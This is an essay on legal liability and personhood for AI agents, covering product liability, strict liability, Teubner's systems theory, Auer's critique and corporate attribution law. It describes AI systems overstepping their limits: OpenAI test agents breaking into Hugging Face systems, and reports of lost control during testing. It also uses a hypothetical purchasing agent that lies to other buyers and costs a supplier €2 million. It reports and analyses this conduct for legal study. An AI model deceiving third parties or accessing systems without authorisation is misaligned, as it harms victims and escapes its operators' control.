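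The directive's main limit is the kind of loss it covers. It compensates death and personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes damage to the product itself, to property used only for professional purposes, and to data used for professional purposes. Only human beings, not companies, can claim. Pure economic loss, discrimination and breaches of privacy are not enough on their own for a claim under the directive, although other rules in national law may cover them. The directive therefore does not cover much of the harm an AI agent could cause in office work.

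American law on software is less settled. In *Garcia v Character Technologies* (May 2025), a mother sued the maker of a chatbot app after her teenage son's suicide. A federal judge in Florida let her product liability claims proceed insofar as they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas its characters expressed. The case settled before trial, so no court decided whether the app was defective.

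### Strict liability for those who use AI

A legislature could also make the operator pay without proof of fault or defect. Two old rules could serve as models, though neither fits software well. Keepers of dangerous animals are strictly liable for many of the injuries the animals cause, and under *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868) English landowners can be liable when something dangerous escapes from their land.

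Britain has a closer model in the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. If an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer. The Act works partly because of conditions that do not yet hold for AI agents in general: cars are easy to identify, they already carry compulsory insurance, and it is usually clear which car hit whom.

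*Law at the Speed of AI* leaves open whether operators of AI agents should be strictly liable. It warns that strict liability could discourage companies from using the agents at all if they lack the means to control and insure the risk. That is a serious drawback if the agents are safer than the people they replace, but much less of one if the agents are profitable only because strangers bear the losses they cause.

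The case for strict liability is stronger when a hacker has taken over the system. In an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*McCullagh on Silicon Agents*, 2026), the lawyer Adrian McCullagh finds that developers and operators of a hacked AI system are ordinarily liable only if their own conduct contributed to the risk, for instance through poor security. The hacker's crime may break the chain of causation, and the hacker is often impossible to find. McCullagh suggests that legislatures consider strict liability or compulsory insurance to fill this gap.

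### Agents without intentions

Some legal rules depend on what the defendant knew or intended, and these rules fit AI agents poorly. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, accept that current AI agents lack intentions in the human sense. They argue that if liability required intention, people could escape it by using an AI system. They propose relying on objective standards, which courts already apply to people. A court can presume that people intend the foreseeable consequences of their actions, or it can disregard intention and require reasonable care.

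Ayres and Balkin describe AI as a technology that people use on other people, and say the law should therefore "keep our focus on the human beings behind it". In copyright cases, they suggest, a court could ask whether the company behind a model had made sufficient efforts to reduce the risk of infringement. If it had, the court could treat the company's practices as fair use without examining whether each output infringes somebody's rights.

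The proposal is attractive, but it leaves open which of two standards the court should apply. Both are called objective, but they differ greatly in who pays. If the court compares the AI agent's behaviour with what a reasonable person would have done in its place, a lie about safety tests falls short, and the company behind the agent is liable however careful it was. If the court instead assesses the company's precautions, as Ayres and Balkin do in the copyright example, a careful company is not liable and the gap remains.

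*Operational Agency* tries to infer the company's fault from the system's behaviour. In its opening example, a user asks an AI agent for a report on market trends, and the agent sets up other agents that copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The article argues that all three ways of holding the user liable under American copyright law fail. The request was too general to count as an act of copying. Contributory liability requires that the user knew of the infringement, and the request gives no evidence of this. Vicarious liability requires a practical ability to supervise the agents, which the user did not have. The developer can reply that its product has many lawful uses.

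Under the article's proposal, a court uses three features of the AI system as evidence about the people behind it. The system's pursuit of goals is a proxy for intent, its ability to predict outcomes is a proxy for foresight, and its safety features are a proxy for the standard of care. The court then draws a graph of who and what influenced the harmful act, from the developer through the companies that adapted or deployed the system to the user, and uses it to divide responsibility. The article applies this method to a car crash, discrimination in housing and in hiring, a police alert and a price-fixing cartel. The system's "agency" is a fiction that the court uses to examine the human choices behind the system.

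The safety features are the most convincing of the three kinds of evidence because people chose them. If a developer left out a cheap check that its competitors use, that is ordinary evidence of carelessness. The other two are harder to accept as proof of anyone's state of mind. An AI agent may predict a consequence that neither its developer nor its operator had thought of. Treating that prediction as the operator's foresight would make the operator liable for something close to the agent's own wrong, rather than for human fault. The framework is more useful for deciding which records a court should look at than for deciding what the developer or operator knew.

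### Who answered for the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that the agents had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and that the company had found no evidence of tampering with its public models. The company did not yet know whose agents they were. It had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

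Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had done it during an internal test of their hacking abilities. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to attack Hugging Face. This could look like a responsibility gap in Matthias's terms, but OpenAI did not describe it as one. In August, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) stated that the incident "should never have occurred". The company had run the test without the safeguards it uses for released models. One of its teams had noticed warning signs in late May. OpenAI also found that its existing monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach if it had been running on the test.

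These admissions make a negligence claim against OpenAI much easier to argue than one against the supplier. OpenAI was both developer and operator, and its own account describes available precautions that it did not use. A court might still find that it took reasonable care, but a claimant would have plenty of evidence to argue otherwise.

Hugging Face has shown little interest in being that claimant. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, called the attack a crime but said that the company did not want to sue and, with about 200 people, lacked the legal resources to do so, as Novak (2026) reported in *Hugging Face Doesn’t Want to Sue OpenAI. It Does Want $100 Million*. The company instead asked OpenAI for $100 million of computing power to build cyber defences and for full records of what the agents had done. OpenAI had agreed to neither request by 27 July, according to Constantin (2026)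 in *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*. It published a technical report the following month and had outside organisations investigate.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a non-profit group, sued OpenAI in September (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). The group seeks no damages, only an order barring OpenAI and its agents from accessing computer systems without authorisation. It relies on California's anti-hacking law and section 1714.46. These may not be enough together, because the anti-hacking law concerns people who knowingly access a system. Section 1714.46 stops OpenAI from blaming its agents' autonomy, but it does not establish that anyone acted knowingly. OpenAI says the suit is "completely without merit".

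California's attorney general followed on 16 November with a *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. It argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. It also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that the company answered subpoenas with little beyond public information. The state claims that OpenAI's practices are a public nuisance, and wants the company to change them and give up the profits they produced, as Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and pointed to its published reports.

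So OpenAI answered for its agents within days, without anyone having to make them legal persons. The lawsuits could deter OpenAI and force it to explain more, but they would not compensate Hugging Face, which is not a party to the non-profit's suit and would not receive the state's civil penalties. Much also depended on OpenAI recognising and disclosing that the agents were its own.

### The supplier's €2 million

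The supplier has a worse case than Hugging Face on almost every point. Its negligence claim fails because we have assumed that the manufacturer and the developer took due care. Even if the manufacturer had left out an obvious check on what its agent could tell other firms, the rule in *Spartan Steel* would bar the claim, because the supplier lost orders but suffered no damage to its property. *Moffatt* does not help the supplier avoid that rule, because Moffatt had relied on what the chatbot said, whereas here the other buyers relied on the purchasing agent's lie.

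The EU directive would exclude the supplier's claim both because the supplier is a company and because its loss is purely economic. No strict liability statute covers purchasing software. Section 14 of the American act could bind the manufacturer to a contract its agent made, but the message to the other buyers was not a contract with the supplier.

In English law, the tort of malicious falsehood covers lies that damage a business. It requires malice, which usually means that the publisher knew the statement was false, did not care whether it was true, or had a dishonest motive. Nobody at the manufacturer knew of the message. Ayres and Balkin's first standard would solve this problem for the supplier by judging the message as if a human buyer had sent it. Their second standard would not, because the manufacturer is assumed to have taken reasonable precautions. *Operational Agency* would direct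 the court to the agent's records, which might show that the agent was pursuing a lower price and predicted that the supplier would lose customers. The records might also show that nothing in the system checked the agent's factual claims before they were sent. The lack of a check could overturn the assumption of reasonable precautions, but if the assumption holds, there is no fault for the framework to trace.

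Defamation is the supplier's best remaining claim, because a defendant can be liable for a false statement without having been careless. A company has to show serious financial loss, and €2 million in lost orders would probably be enough. The difficulty, as the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce identified, is whether the manufacturer participated in or authorised the publication. If an English court reasoned as the Hamburg court did about Grok, it would treat the message as the manufacturer's own statement, and the supplier could recover its loss. If it instead required a human decision to publish, the supplier would bear the whole €2 million, because the only human decision was to seek a better price.

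## How systems theory explains what an actor is

Whether the supplier can win in defamation depends largely on whose statement the false message was, and inspecting the software will not settle that. Niklas Luhmann, a German sociologist who died in 1998, developed a theory of society in which attribution creates every actor, including human ones. *Rights of Non-humans?* (Teubner 2007), the lecture version of a 2006 article, extended the theory to animals and software. The software it discusses is much simpler than today's AI agents, but little in the argument depends on that.

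### Society as communication

For Luhmann, society consists of communications, such as orders, promises, judgments and payments, each of which responds to earlier ones and prompts later ones. These communications could not happen without human beings, but human beings are part of society's environment, as animals and machines are, rather than part of society itself.

Thoughts never enter communication directly. When a buyer emails a complaint, the supplier has only the email to go on. The buyer may be furious or merely following a procedure, and the supplier can find out which only through more communication. Luhmann therefore treats minds and societies as separate systems that constantly affect each other without merging. Langford (2025) explains in *Between social science and cognitive science* that he took this model from the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela. In their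 work on cognition, a system keeps itself going through its own operations and has no direct contact with the outside world.

Law is one such system within society. A public outcry may prompt a legislature to act, but it changes the law only through a statute or a judgment. According to Langford, in Teubner's version of the theory, the legal system's own communication also produces legal persons.

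Luhmann defines communication from the recipient's point of view. Esposito (2017), in *Artificial Communication?*, sets out its three parts: the information, the utterance (someone's act of conveying it) and the understanding, in which a recipient grasps that someone has conveyed this information. A speech that nobody hears is not communication. If a man waves away a fly and a neighbour takes it for a greeting, communication has occurred, even though the man did not intend it. A geologist can learn a lot from a layer of rock, but the rock does not communicate, because the geologist does not think it is trying to convey anything.

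An utterance needs an author so that the recipient knows whom to answer or complain to. In Luhmann's theory, this author is a "person", an address to which people attribute communications and attach expectations. Teubner recalls that the Latin *persona* was an actor's mask. The same human being wears one mask for the tax office and another for the family doctor, and neither the office nor the doctor deals with the whole human being.

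Bora (2019), a sociologist responding to Teubner in *Kommunikationsadressen als digitale Rechtssubjekte*, explains that without such addresses, the search for whoever is responsible could go on forever. An inquiry into a crash could pass from the driver to the driving instructor, then to the agency that licensed the instructor, and so on. Attributing the crash to a person stops the search. Bora compares persons to vanishing points, which an artist needs to draw a three-dimensional scene on flat paper even though they are not objects in the scene.

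### How a company becomes an actor

If persons are addresses, a company can be a person as easily as a human being can. Luhmann sets two conditions for a collective actor, which Teubner adopts. A chain of communications has to include a description of itself, so that letters, minutes and contracts refer to "the company" as a single thing. People also have to treat some of these communications as acts of the thing described. For example, when a purchasing manager signs an order for bearings, everyone involved says that the company has bought bearings. When both conditions hold, a collective actor exists, and it consists of communications rather than people. This helps explain why a company still owes its old debts even after replacing all its staff and shareholders.

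Many economists regard a company as a bundle of contracts between individuals, and its legal personality as convenient shorthand. Teubner replies that companies form strategies and preferences that cannot be reduced to those of their members, managers or owners, though he concedes that this is controversial. He also points to groups of companies and federal states, which could not exist unless the law treated their parts as persons. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit also argue that groups can be agents, but they start from how a group forms its judgements, whereas Luhmann starts from how communication describes the group.

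On Luhmann's account, something becomes an actor mostly because of conditions outside it. Markets turn firms into single actors because buyers and sellers need someone to deal with. International politics does the same to territories and peoples, which have to organise themselves as states to take part. A state counts as an actor, whether or not it has a mind or a soul, if other participants attribute acts to it and it is organised well enough for them to keep doing so.

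### The rats of Autun

Teubner opens the lecture with a much stranger attribution from 1522, when a church court in Autun, France, tried some rats for the felony of eating and destroying the local barley. The bishop's vicar summoned them and appointed a lawyer, Barthélemy Chassenée, to defend them. Chassenée cited the Bible, Aristotle, Virgil and various saints who had cursed slugs and eels, but won on procedure. The court could not decide how long the rats should have to appear, so it adjourned the case indefinitely and gave judgment for them by default.

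Historians know of more than two hundred such trials in Western Europe between the ninth and nineteenth centuries. Other defendants fared worse than the rats. A dog in Austria spent a year in prison, and a Russian he-goat was exiled to Siberia.

Teubner accepts that science reduced the number of actors in the legal world, but argues that ignorance alone does not explain these trials, because who counts as an actor depends on how a society is organised. Slaves and women were always human beings, yet their capacity to act in law changed greatly over time. Modern law stopped summoning rats, but it also gave companies a much larger role than they had in medieval law.

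### Why people personify things

Theorists give several reasons why societies treat non-human things as persons. Economists point out that it is cheaper to make one contract with a company than a hundred with its members. Sociologists stress that members can pool their resources, and lawyers stress that a church or a state outlives its officers. Teubner adds that personification helps people cope with uncertainty.

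Suppose that the supplier's sales manager negotiates with the manufacturer's AI agent. If the manager regards the agent as a machine, he or she has to work out what causes its outputs, which is hopeless for someone who sees only its messages. Regarding it as a negotiating partner replaces this uncertainty about causes with uncertainty about how the partner will react to an offer. The manager is no more certain than before, but can now proceed by proposing a discount of 2 per cent, seeing what comes back and adjusting the next offer.

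Teubner finds three presumptions in this change of attitude. First, the manager treats the agent as a black box, no longer trying to understand its inner workings and learning from its responses instead. Second, the manager assumes double contingency, meaning that each side's choice depends on what it expects the other to choose. The manager holds back the best offer in case the agent rejects the opening one, and supposes that the agent is doing something similar. Third, the manager presumes addressability, meaning that one can talk to the agent and it will understand and answer. At this point people usually also attribute human qualities to the agent, such as free choice, a wish to survive or even empathy.

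Teubner calls these presumptions fictions, which can be useful without being true. The theory resembles the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", in which we predict what a thing will do by assuming that it has beliefs and goals and acts on them rationally. According to Teubner, Dennett wants to predict rational behaviour, whereas personification guides how we act towards the other party, whether or not that party is rational.

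He also says that personification works only under certain conditions, but he doesn't spell them all out. The trial of the rats at Autun suggests that one condition is that the two sides can adjust to each other. Nothing the rats did depended on what the court did, so neither side could adjust to the other. An AI agent that bargains over a price easily meets this condition.

But even successful personification has limits. By treating the agent as a partner, the sales manager could learn how it bargained, but not that it was also writing to other buyers. Someone who wants to know why the agent lied has to look for causes in its instructions, records and training. Personification therefore works well for dealing with an opaque system but explains it poorly, which is a problem because accountability is supposed to include explanation.

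### Actants and hybrids

Luhmann recognised only human beings and social systems, such as companies and states, as actors. In his view, computers manipulate symbols but do not form meaning. Teubner thinks Luhmann had good reasons for this limit, chiefly the success of organisations as actors, but finds none of them compelling. After all, people were buying tickets from machines long before AI agents, and lawyers found ways to treat those purchases as binding contracts without a meeting of minds.

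Teubner borrows two ideas from the French sociologist Bruno Latour. One is the actant, a non-human thing that makes a difference to what others do. An actant has to resist us, meaning that existing knowledge does not let us predict or control it, but it does not need to reflect, feel or communicate. Of the three presumptions, actants need only double contingency. Someone who plays chess against the computer Deep Blue has to treat it as choosing between moves, whether or not its program fixes every move in advance.

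Latour applies the term "actor" very widely, and Bora reports a criticism by the sociologist Florian Muhle that this approach leaves the concept empty. Teubner partly answers the criticism by limiting the term to things whose behaviour we can treat as a rudimentary kind of meaning, which in practice are domestic animals and adaptable software. This excludes a loose roof tile, even though it can make a difference to the pedestrian below.

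Many purposes require more than choosing between options. A party to a complicated contract may have to explain itself, make promises and settle disputes. Latour's second idea, the hybrid, combines actants with people who can do these things. In a purchasing department, for example, staff might brief an AI agent, question its ranking of suppliers and have it revise the ranking. After a year, the department may favour certain suppliers for reasons that nobody in it could fully give. Teubner argues that such an association develops preferences and interests of its own. Its members act for it, much as managers act for a company, but may put their own interests first. He suggests that the law could respond as it has with companies, for instance by imposing duties like those of directors and limiting what members may do in the hybrid's name.

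Teubner raises the objection that only the people are actors, since they do all the visible acting. He answers that the software influences them so strongly that the result differs from anything they would have decided alone. This can't be quite enough, since a good map also changes where people go, and we do not treat hikers and their maps as a joint actor. The stronger reason is that nobody can separate the contributions in a real hybrid. This fits the department in which staff and software keep revising each other's work. It fits the supplier case less well, because the agent wrote its message alone and someone could probably confirm this from the records.

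### Each field has its own actors

Latour imagined a single great collective that would debate which new actors to admit and then decide. Teubner doubts that any such body exists or will exist. Politics, law, the economy and science each decide separately who counts as an actor, and their answers often differ. Social movements are powerful in politics but have no legal personality. Trade unions were in the same position at the start of the twentieth century, while the companies they bargained with were legal persons. Some economists deny that firms are actors, while the law grants firms constitutional rights.

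These disagreements reflect the different information each field requires about its participants. Market transactions depend on what participants prefer, while courts must decide which of their interests the law protects. Software that is good at maximising returns may therefore become an actor in certain markets and perhaps in court. Teubner expects it to fail in politics, and even more so in morality and religion.

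The law can also grant an entity only part of a person's legal status. Teubner sees many positions between a thing and a full person, from having an interest that the law merely protects, to holding partial rights, to having a limited capacity to act. The idea of fitting an AI agent's legal status to its role comes from this view.

Teubner ends the lecture more worried than its title suggests. Rights for animals are defensive, since they protect animals from human beings. He thinks legal status for software does the opposite, creating "aggressive new action centers" against which society has to defend itself, and he asks whether people will be able to bring transactions run by software back under human control. So even the best-known theorist of legal status for software does not propose it for the software's benefit.

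### Communicating without understanding

All this assumes that software can take part in communication. Luhmann's definition of communication allows this even if the software understands nothing, because it requires only that a recipient can take what happened as someone's utterance of some information. Teubner compares exchanges with software to prayer. Believers address God and find answers, and as a social practice this works the same way whether or not God exists. Exchanges with software are similarly one-sided, but Teubner argues that they can still form a genuine social system, because people understand the software's replies as replies.

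Esposito, who also works with Luhmann's theory, is more cautious. She agrees that communication does not require the participants to share thoughts, but she thinks it depends on double contingency, and she asks whether software provides that. A watch, for example, gives us information without double contingency. We do not get angry with it for being late, and if it behaves unpredictably we conclude that it is broken.

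Luhmann's card index comes closer. Over decades he filled a box with notes and cross-references, until a query could turn up combinations he had never put there. He described this, partly as a joke, as communicating with the box. Robotic toys can also surprise children, but Esposito thinks a child who talks to one mostly sees their own choices reflected back, which she calls virtual contingency.

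In Esposito's view, algorithms that learn from many people do something new. Her main example is Google's original method of ranking web pages, which ignored what the pages said and counted the links to them, giving more weight to links from important pages. Someone who searches with it gets an answer made from other people's choices, though none of those people had that answer in mind. The unpredictability is real but comes from the other users, not the machine, and Esposito calls this virtual double contingency. She leaves open whether to call the exchange communication or to find another concept for it, a question Luhmann had also left open in 1997. In her later book, *Artificial Communication*, she still emphasizes communication and argues that comparing algorithms with human intelligence is misleading.

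Her account of borrowed unpredictability fits today's AI agents quite well, since they learn from enormous amounts of human writing. But she was writing in 2017 about programs that, she said, did not imagine the other side's perspective. An AI agent that words a message for its likely effect on a particular buyer, and rewrites it when the buyer objects, behaves much more like a partner in double contingency. Whether it counts as one does not depend on whether it understands anything, though understanding may matter a great deal for other purposes.

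The more difficult step is from communication to legal persons. In a German blog post, *Digitale Rechtssubjekte?*, Teubner (2019) treats software agents as equivalent to companies. He describes a company as a chain of messages and a software agent as a flow of information, and says that in both cases society attributes the capacity to act to a process of communication. This parallel is weaker than it looks, because he requires a self-description for companies but does not mention this condition for software. The 2007 lecture had also grouped informational processes with mental and organic ones, as things that can influence communication but are not communication themselves. On that view, a software agent resembles a human mind more than a company, because it is an opaque process behind a mask.

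Another question is whose mask it is. Bora suggests looking at words such as "I" and "you", whose reference depends on who is speaking. If software takes its turn in a conversation and uses these words properly, it works as an address, whether or not it has a will. Chatbots do this easily. But an AI agent that writes "we have found that these parts fail safety tests" on behalf of a manufacturer may mean the manufacturer by "we".

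In the supplier case, the other buyers read the message, took it as a warning and cancelled their orders, so communication took place under any definition. If the message carried the manufacturer's name, they probably thought the manufacturer was warning them. Luhmann's theory would then lead to the same answer as the Hamburg court reached about Grok, and the AI agent would not have to be an actor. The answer might be different if the agent had written under its own name and had a history of dealings that the buyers knew.

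### From social fact to legal rule

The abstract of Teubner's *Digitale Rechtssubjekte?* (2018), the longer article behind the blog post, states that software agents have already become "non-human members of society" because people attribute actions to them. The people of Autun treated rats as defendants, but few of us would consider that a reason to summon rats to court. Similarly, even if people treat an AI agent as an actor, it does not follow that the law should.

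In *Rechtsfähige Softwareagenten* (2019), the legal scholar Marietta Auer argues that modelling software as an actor in a sociological theory does not show that it is one, and that even a collective that communicates need not be a legal person. Producers are liable for defective products whatever their legal form, and this liability does not give them a new legal status. Auer adds that if every genuine system had to be a legal person, ecosystems would have to be legal persons too. She would rather give legal personality to forests, ponds and mudflats than to software.

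In Teubner's account, each social field sets its own criteria for what counts as an actor, so the law can set its own too. He proposes that the law treat a software agent as autonomous if it has to choose between alternatives, chooses by optimising several criteria, and behaves in ways a programmer can neither predict nor explain afterwards, but only correct after the event. People who delegate such decisions to software create a responsibility gap, and the new legal status is meant to stop that gap from growing. Teubner also appeals to equal treatment. Under German law, someone who performs a contract through a human helper is liable for the helper's breaches, and he argues that they should not escape liability by giving the same job to software.

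This fills the gap in the argument with a value judgement, as any such argument must. Equal treatment is an attractive principle, and Lim and Morgan's defence of victims' rights relies on a similar one. But it supports holding the person who uses the software liable, and a legislature could do that directly by making operators answer for software as they would for staff. Whether the software must also be a legal actor is a separate question. Teubner thinks it must, because a legal helper needs some legal capacity and because the operator should be liable for wrongful decisions rather than for running a dangerous machine. Auer thinks it is enough for courts to make duties of care more objective and shift the burden of proof.

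Auer also disputes the threshold itself, because decisions with unpredictable results are common in construction and road traffic, and nobody concludes that they create a legal person. In private law, autonomy means the ability to arrange one's own affairs responsibly, for example by making binding contracts, and Auer sees no way to derive that ability from unpredictability. She also does not think that the threat of liability can influence software, and argues that it would be simpler to program the software not to make forbidden deals. This objection about liability is serious for any scheme in which the software itself pays. It is weaker where the operator pays for the software's wrongs, since the operator can respond by choosing or supervising the software differently.

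Teubner and Auer also disagree about whose view rests on a fiction. Most German lawyers hold that when software concludes a contract, the human being or company behind it has made the declaration. Teubner calls this an untenable fiction where the software really decided, and says that those who think such delegation violates human dignity should ban it rather than pretend it did not happen. Auer replies that there is nothing to ban, because only human beings make autonomous decisions in the legal sense. In her view, Teubner invents the software's declaration to justify the legal status that such a declaration presupposes.

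Teubner's objection to fictions is odd, because he describes personification as a set of them. If attribution is functional, the law could attribute a statement to either the manufacturer or the agent, and the better choice is whichever does more for the people affected. The older fiction, which attributes what software says to the person or company behind it, has worked reasonably well for contracts. Chopra and White conclude in *Artificial Agents* that treating software as a legal person is neither necessary nor desirable for explaining the contracts it makes. The case for a new status is stronger where the older fiction leaves a victim without a remedy, as it may leave the supplier. Even then, Auer points out that the law deliberately leaves most accidental losses with the people who suffer them. A gap is therefore a reason to look for a new rule only if the victim should not have to bear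 the loss.

### Attribution and blame

Systems theory can describe how people come to blame someone, but it is little help in judging whether they are right. Luhmann's concepts fit the trial at Autun well, where the court accused rats of a felony. To conclude that rats do not deserve punishment for eating barley, we need a view from outside the theory about what makes punishment deserved, such as Sparrow's.

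Teubner largely accepts this. He insists that the law should not wait until software has feelings, self-awareness, the capacity to suffer or a "digital conscience". Moral philosophers tend to look for just these properties before they blame anyone. His legal actor can therefore commit a wrong without being blameworthy, which is consistent if law and morality each set their own criteria. Auer complains that Teubner gives a bare capacity for unpredictable decisions the overtones of moral autonomy. This is unfair with regard to the digital conscience, which he mentions only to say that the law should not require it. But words like "misconduct" do carry those overtones, and an angry victim is unlikely to separate the legal meaning from the moral one.

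Bora questions whether human beings are so different from software. Philosophers since Nietzsche have doubted that free will can be the final basis of responsibility, and Bora treats the human author, too, as an address that communication produces. This may be right about free will, but people still differ from software in how they can respond to blame. A person can feel ashamed, apologise and try to make amends. These responses are much of the point of blaming someone, and they matter whether or not anyone's will is free.

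Bora's own account of addresses also suggests a danger, which is that the search for a responsible party can end too early. He describes an almost collusive relation between programmer, program and operator that makes responsibility vanish. Attributing the decision to the software prevents this, since the search can end there. But if a court named the purchasing agent as the author of the lie and looked no further, nobody would ask why the manufacturer had let it write to strangers unchecked.

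## The company as a model for an AI person

Companies create a similar danger, because the people who run a company can try to shift the blame for their actions onto it. Yet the law has treated organisations as persons for centuries, and supporters of legal personality for AI agents often cite this precedent. Chesterman traces the practice from medieval guilds and church bodies to the joint-stock companies of the seventeenth century. Legal personality had practical purposes from the start. It allowed an organisation to outlive its members, and it allowed people to invest in the organisation without risking everything they owned.

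### What personality does for a company

A company can own property, employ people, make contracts, and sue and be sued in its own name. People could arrange some of this by contract. In *The Essential Role of Organizational Law*, Hansmann and Kraakman (2000) ask what people could not arrange without the law's help. Before others will rely on its promises, a firm needs managers with clear authority to commit it and a pool of assets that its creditors can claim if it breaks them. A human trader has both, because the law lets people bind themselves and lets their creditors seize what they own. A company also has both, but its pool of assets is separate from the property of its owners and managers.

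The separation protects the company and its shareholders from each other's creditors. Suppose Ana owns half the shares in a bakery company that has €100,000 in ovens and cash. If she goes bankrupt, her personal creditors can take her shares but not the ovens, and the bakery's flour supplier has first claim on the bakery's assets. Hansmann and Kraakman call this affirmative asset partitioning. If instead the bakery fails owing €150,000, its creditors share the €100,000 and cannot take Ana's house. This is defensive asset partitioning, better known as limited liability.

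Limited liability is the better known of the two, but Hansmann and Kraakman consider it much less important. A firm could write limited liability into its own contracts, but to protect the ovens by contract, Ana would need the agreement of all her present and future personal creditors. *Organizational Law As Commitment Device* (Ricks 2016) describes asset partitioning as the dominant view among scholars of business law.

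An AI agent with its own fund could offer its trading partners the same assurance. If the manufacturer in the supplier case went bankrupt, the manufacturer's bank could not empty the purchasing agent's fund, and firms with unpaid invoices to the agent would have first claim on it. But Hansmann and Kraakman use "creditors" to mean people with a contractual claim. These people choose to deal with a company, and they can check its accounts, ask for a guarantee or charge more. A pedestrian hit by a delivery robot has no such choice. The supplier could bargain over the price of its parts, but not over what the agent told other buyers. The economic case for separate assets is therefore weaker for victims of wrongs than for trading partners.

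### Whose acts count as the company's

A company has no body or brain, so the law needs rules of attribution to decide whose acts and knowledge count as the company's. The leading case is *Meridian Global Funds Management Asia Ltd v The Securities Commission*, which the Privy Council, a court in London, decided in 1995 on appeal from New Zealand. Two employees of Meridian, a Hong Kong investment company, secretly joined a plot to take over a New Zealand company and use its money for their own purposes. One of them, Koo, was Meridian's chief investment officer. They bought a 49 per cent stake for NZ$18.2 million with funds under Meridian's management. The law required a company to give notice once it knew it held a stake that large. Meridian gave none, and its board and managing director did not know it held the shares.

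New Zealand's Court of Appeal decided that Meridian knew, because Koo was its "directing mind and will", a phrase from a 1915 shipping case. According to a lecture published by Lincoln's Inn (2018), Lord Hoffmann's opinion in *Meridian* ended the phrase's canonical status. Hoffmann agreed that Meridian knew, but for a different reason.

In Hoffmann's account, there is "no such thing as the company as such" behind the rules that attribute acts and knowledge to it. A court looks first at the company's constitution and at company law, under which a board resolution, for example, is the company's own decision. It then looks at the general rules of agency and vicarious liability. Sometimes neither gives a sensible answer, typically because a statute requires that the defendant itself did or knew something. The court must then make a special rule that serves the statute's purpose. A duty to disclose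 large shareholdings would achieve little if companies could escape it by not telling their boards about the purchases. Koo had bought the shares with Meridian's authority, so his knowledge counted as Meridian's.

The same act can count as a company's for one purpose and not for another. In *Jetivia v Bilta* (2015), two directors, one of them the sole shareholder, had used Bilta for a tax fraud that left it insolvent. Bilta's liquidators sued the directors and others who had allegedly helped them. Some of the defendants argued that Bilta could not sue over a fraud to which it was a party. The UK Supreme Court rejected this defence. Lord Mance explained that Bilta could treat the directors' acts as its own to show that it had become liable to outsiders, yet deny that they were its own when suing the directors. Otherwise directors could never be liable to a company they had used for fraud.

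This is functional attribution, and it is close to what Teubner recommends. But every rule in *Meridian* starts with something a human did or knew. Mance stresses that a company "can only act through natural persons", whereas an AI agent can write and send a message without one.

The rules may be more useful for attributing an AI agent's conduct to the company that uses it. The supplier case resembles *Meridian* in that the manufacturer authorised the agent to deal with other firms, and the agent acted wrongly without the board's knowledge. An English court could ask, as Hoffmann did, whose knowledge should count as the company's, here in malicious falsehood. If the agent's records showed that it had no evidence against the supplier's parts, the court might treat that as something the manufacturer knew. The court would have to go further than *Meridian*, where the knowledge was a human's,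 but could do so without creating a new legal person.

### Three theories of the company

Lawyers have never agreed on what a company is. The philosopher John Dewey observed in 1926 that courts manage without such agreement and that theory sometimes hinders them. The theories matter more when someone proposes a new kind of legal person, because each gives a different reason why the law accepted companies as persons. Chesterman describes three such theories.

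The fiction or concession theory holds that a company exists because the state says so. In 1819 the US Supreme Court called the corporation "an artificial being, invisible, intangible, and existing only in contemplation of law". The German legal philosopher Gustav Radbruch took a similar view even of human beings, writing that all persons "are creations of the legal" order (quoted in *The Legal Person and Its Other*). If the theory is right, nothing about software prevents a legislature from making it a person too, but the theory gives no reason to do so.

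On the aggregate theory, a company is shorthand for arrangements between people. This theory fits AI agents badly because they have no members. The law could use an agent's name for an arrangement between its developer, operator and insurer, but the agent itself would not then be the legal person. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* similarly argues that the legal person associated with a river is really an organisation of human beings with rights and duties concerning the river. A legislature can create or abolish that legal person, but it cannot abolish the river.

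The real-entity theory holds that companies have interests and identities of their own, which the law recognises rather than invents. Some philosophers go further and regard companies as moral persons. Chesterman finds the theory more popular among theorists and sociologists than among legislators and judges. The real-entity theory offers the best argument for AI personality, but only if AI agents share whatever makes companies real actors.

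### Real capacities or attribution

Teubner holds that companies are actors because society keeps attributing acts to them. The philosophers List and Pettit hold that a group must have certain capacities to be an actor, whatever people say about it. *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021) sets out these capacities and applies them to AI.

In List's sense, an agent represents how things are, has goals, and can act on its representations to pursue those goals. A firm that lowers its prices because it expects a new competitor meets this description, while a group of pedestrians who happen to be on the same street does not. Economists explain what firms do by treating them as agents, and List takes the success of these explanations as evidence that firms are agents. The evidence is not conclusive, because something could look like an agent without having representations or goals.

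To be responsible, an agent must also be able to judge right from wrong and respond to that judgement. It needs access to the relevant information and control over its choice. List thinks a well-organised company can meet these conditions, for instance through compliance departments and ethics committees. Outsiders can then give the company moral reasons and expect a reply, which makes it what Pettit calls "conversable".

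List illustrates the responsibility gap with the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the ferry company, yet the courts held nobody responsible to a degree that seemed adequate. List argues that holding the company itself responsible could have closed this gap. List (2019) uses the same reasoning in an earlier chapter, *Group Responsibility*, to support both civil and criminal liability for companies.

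But List does not think a responsibility gap is enough to make something responsible. If a hurricane destroys a town and no person is to blame, the hurricane is not to blame either. Similarly, the supplier's loss does not by itself show that the agent is guilty.

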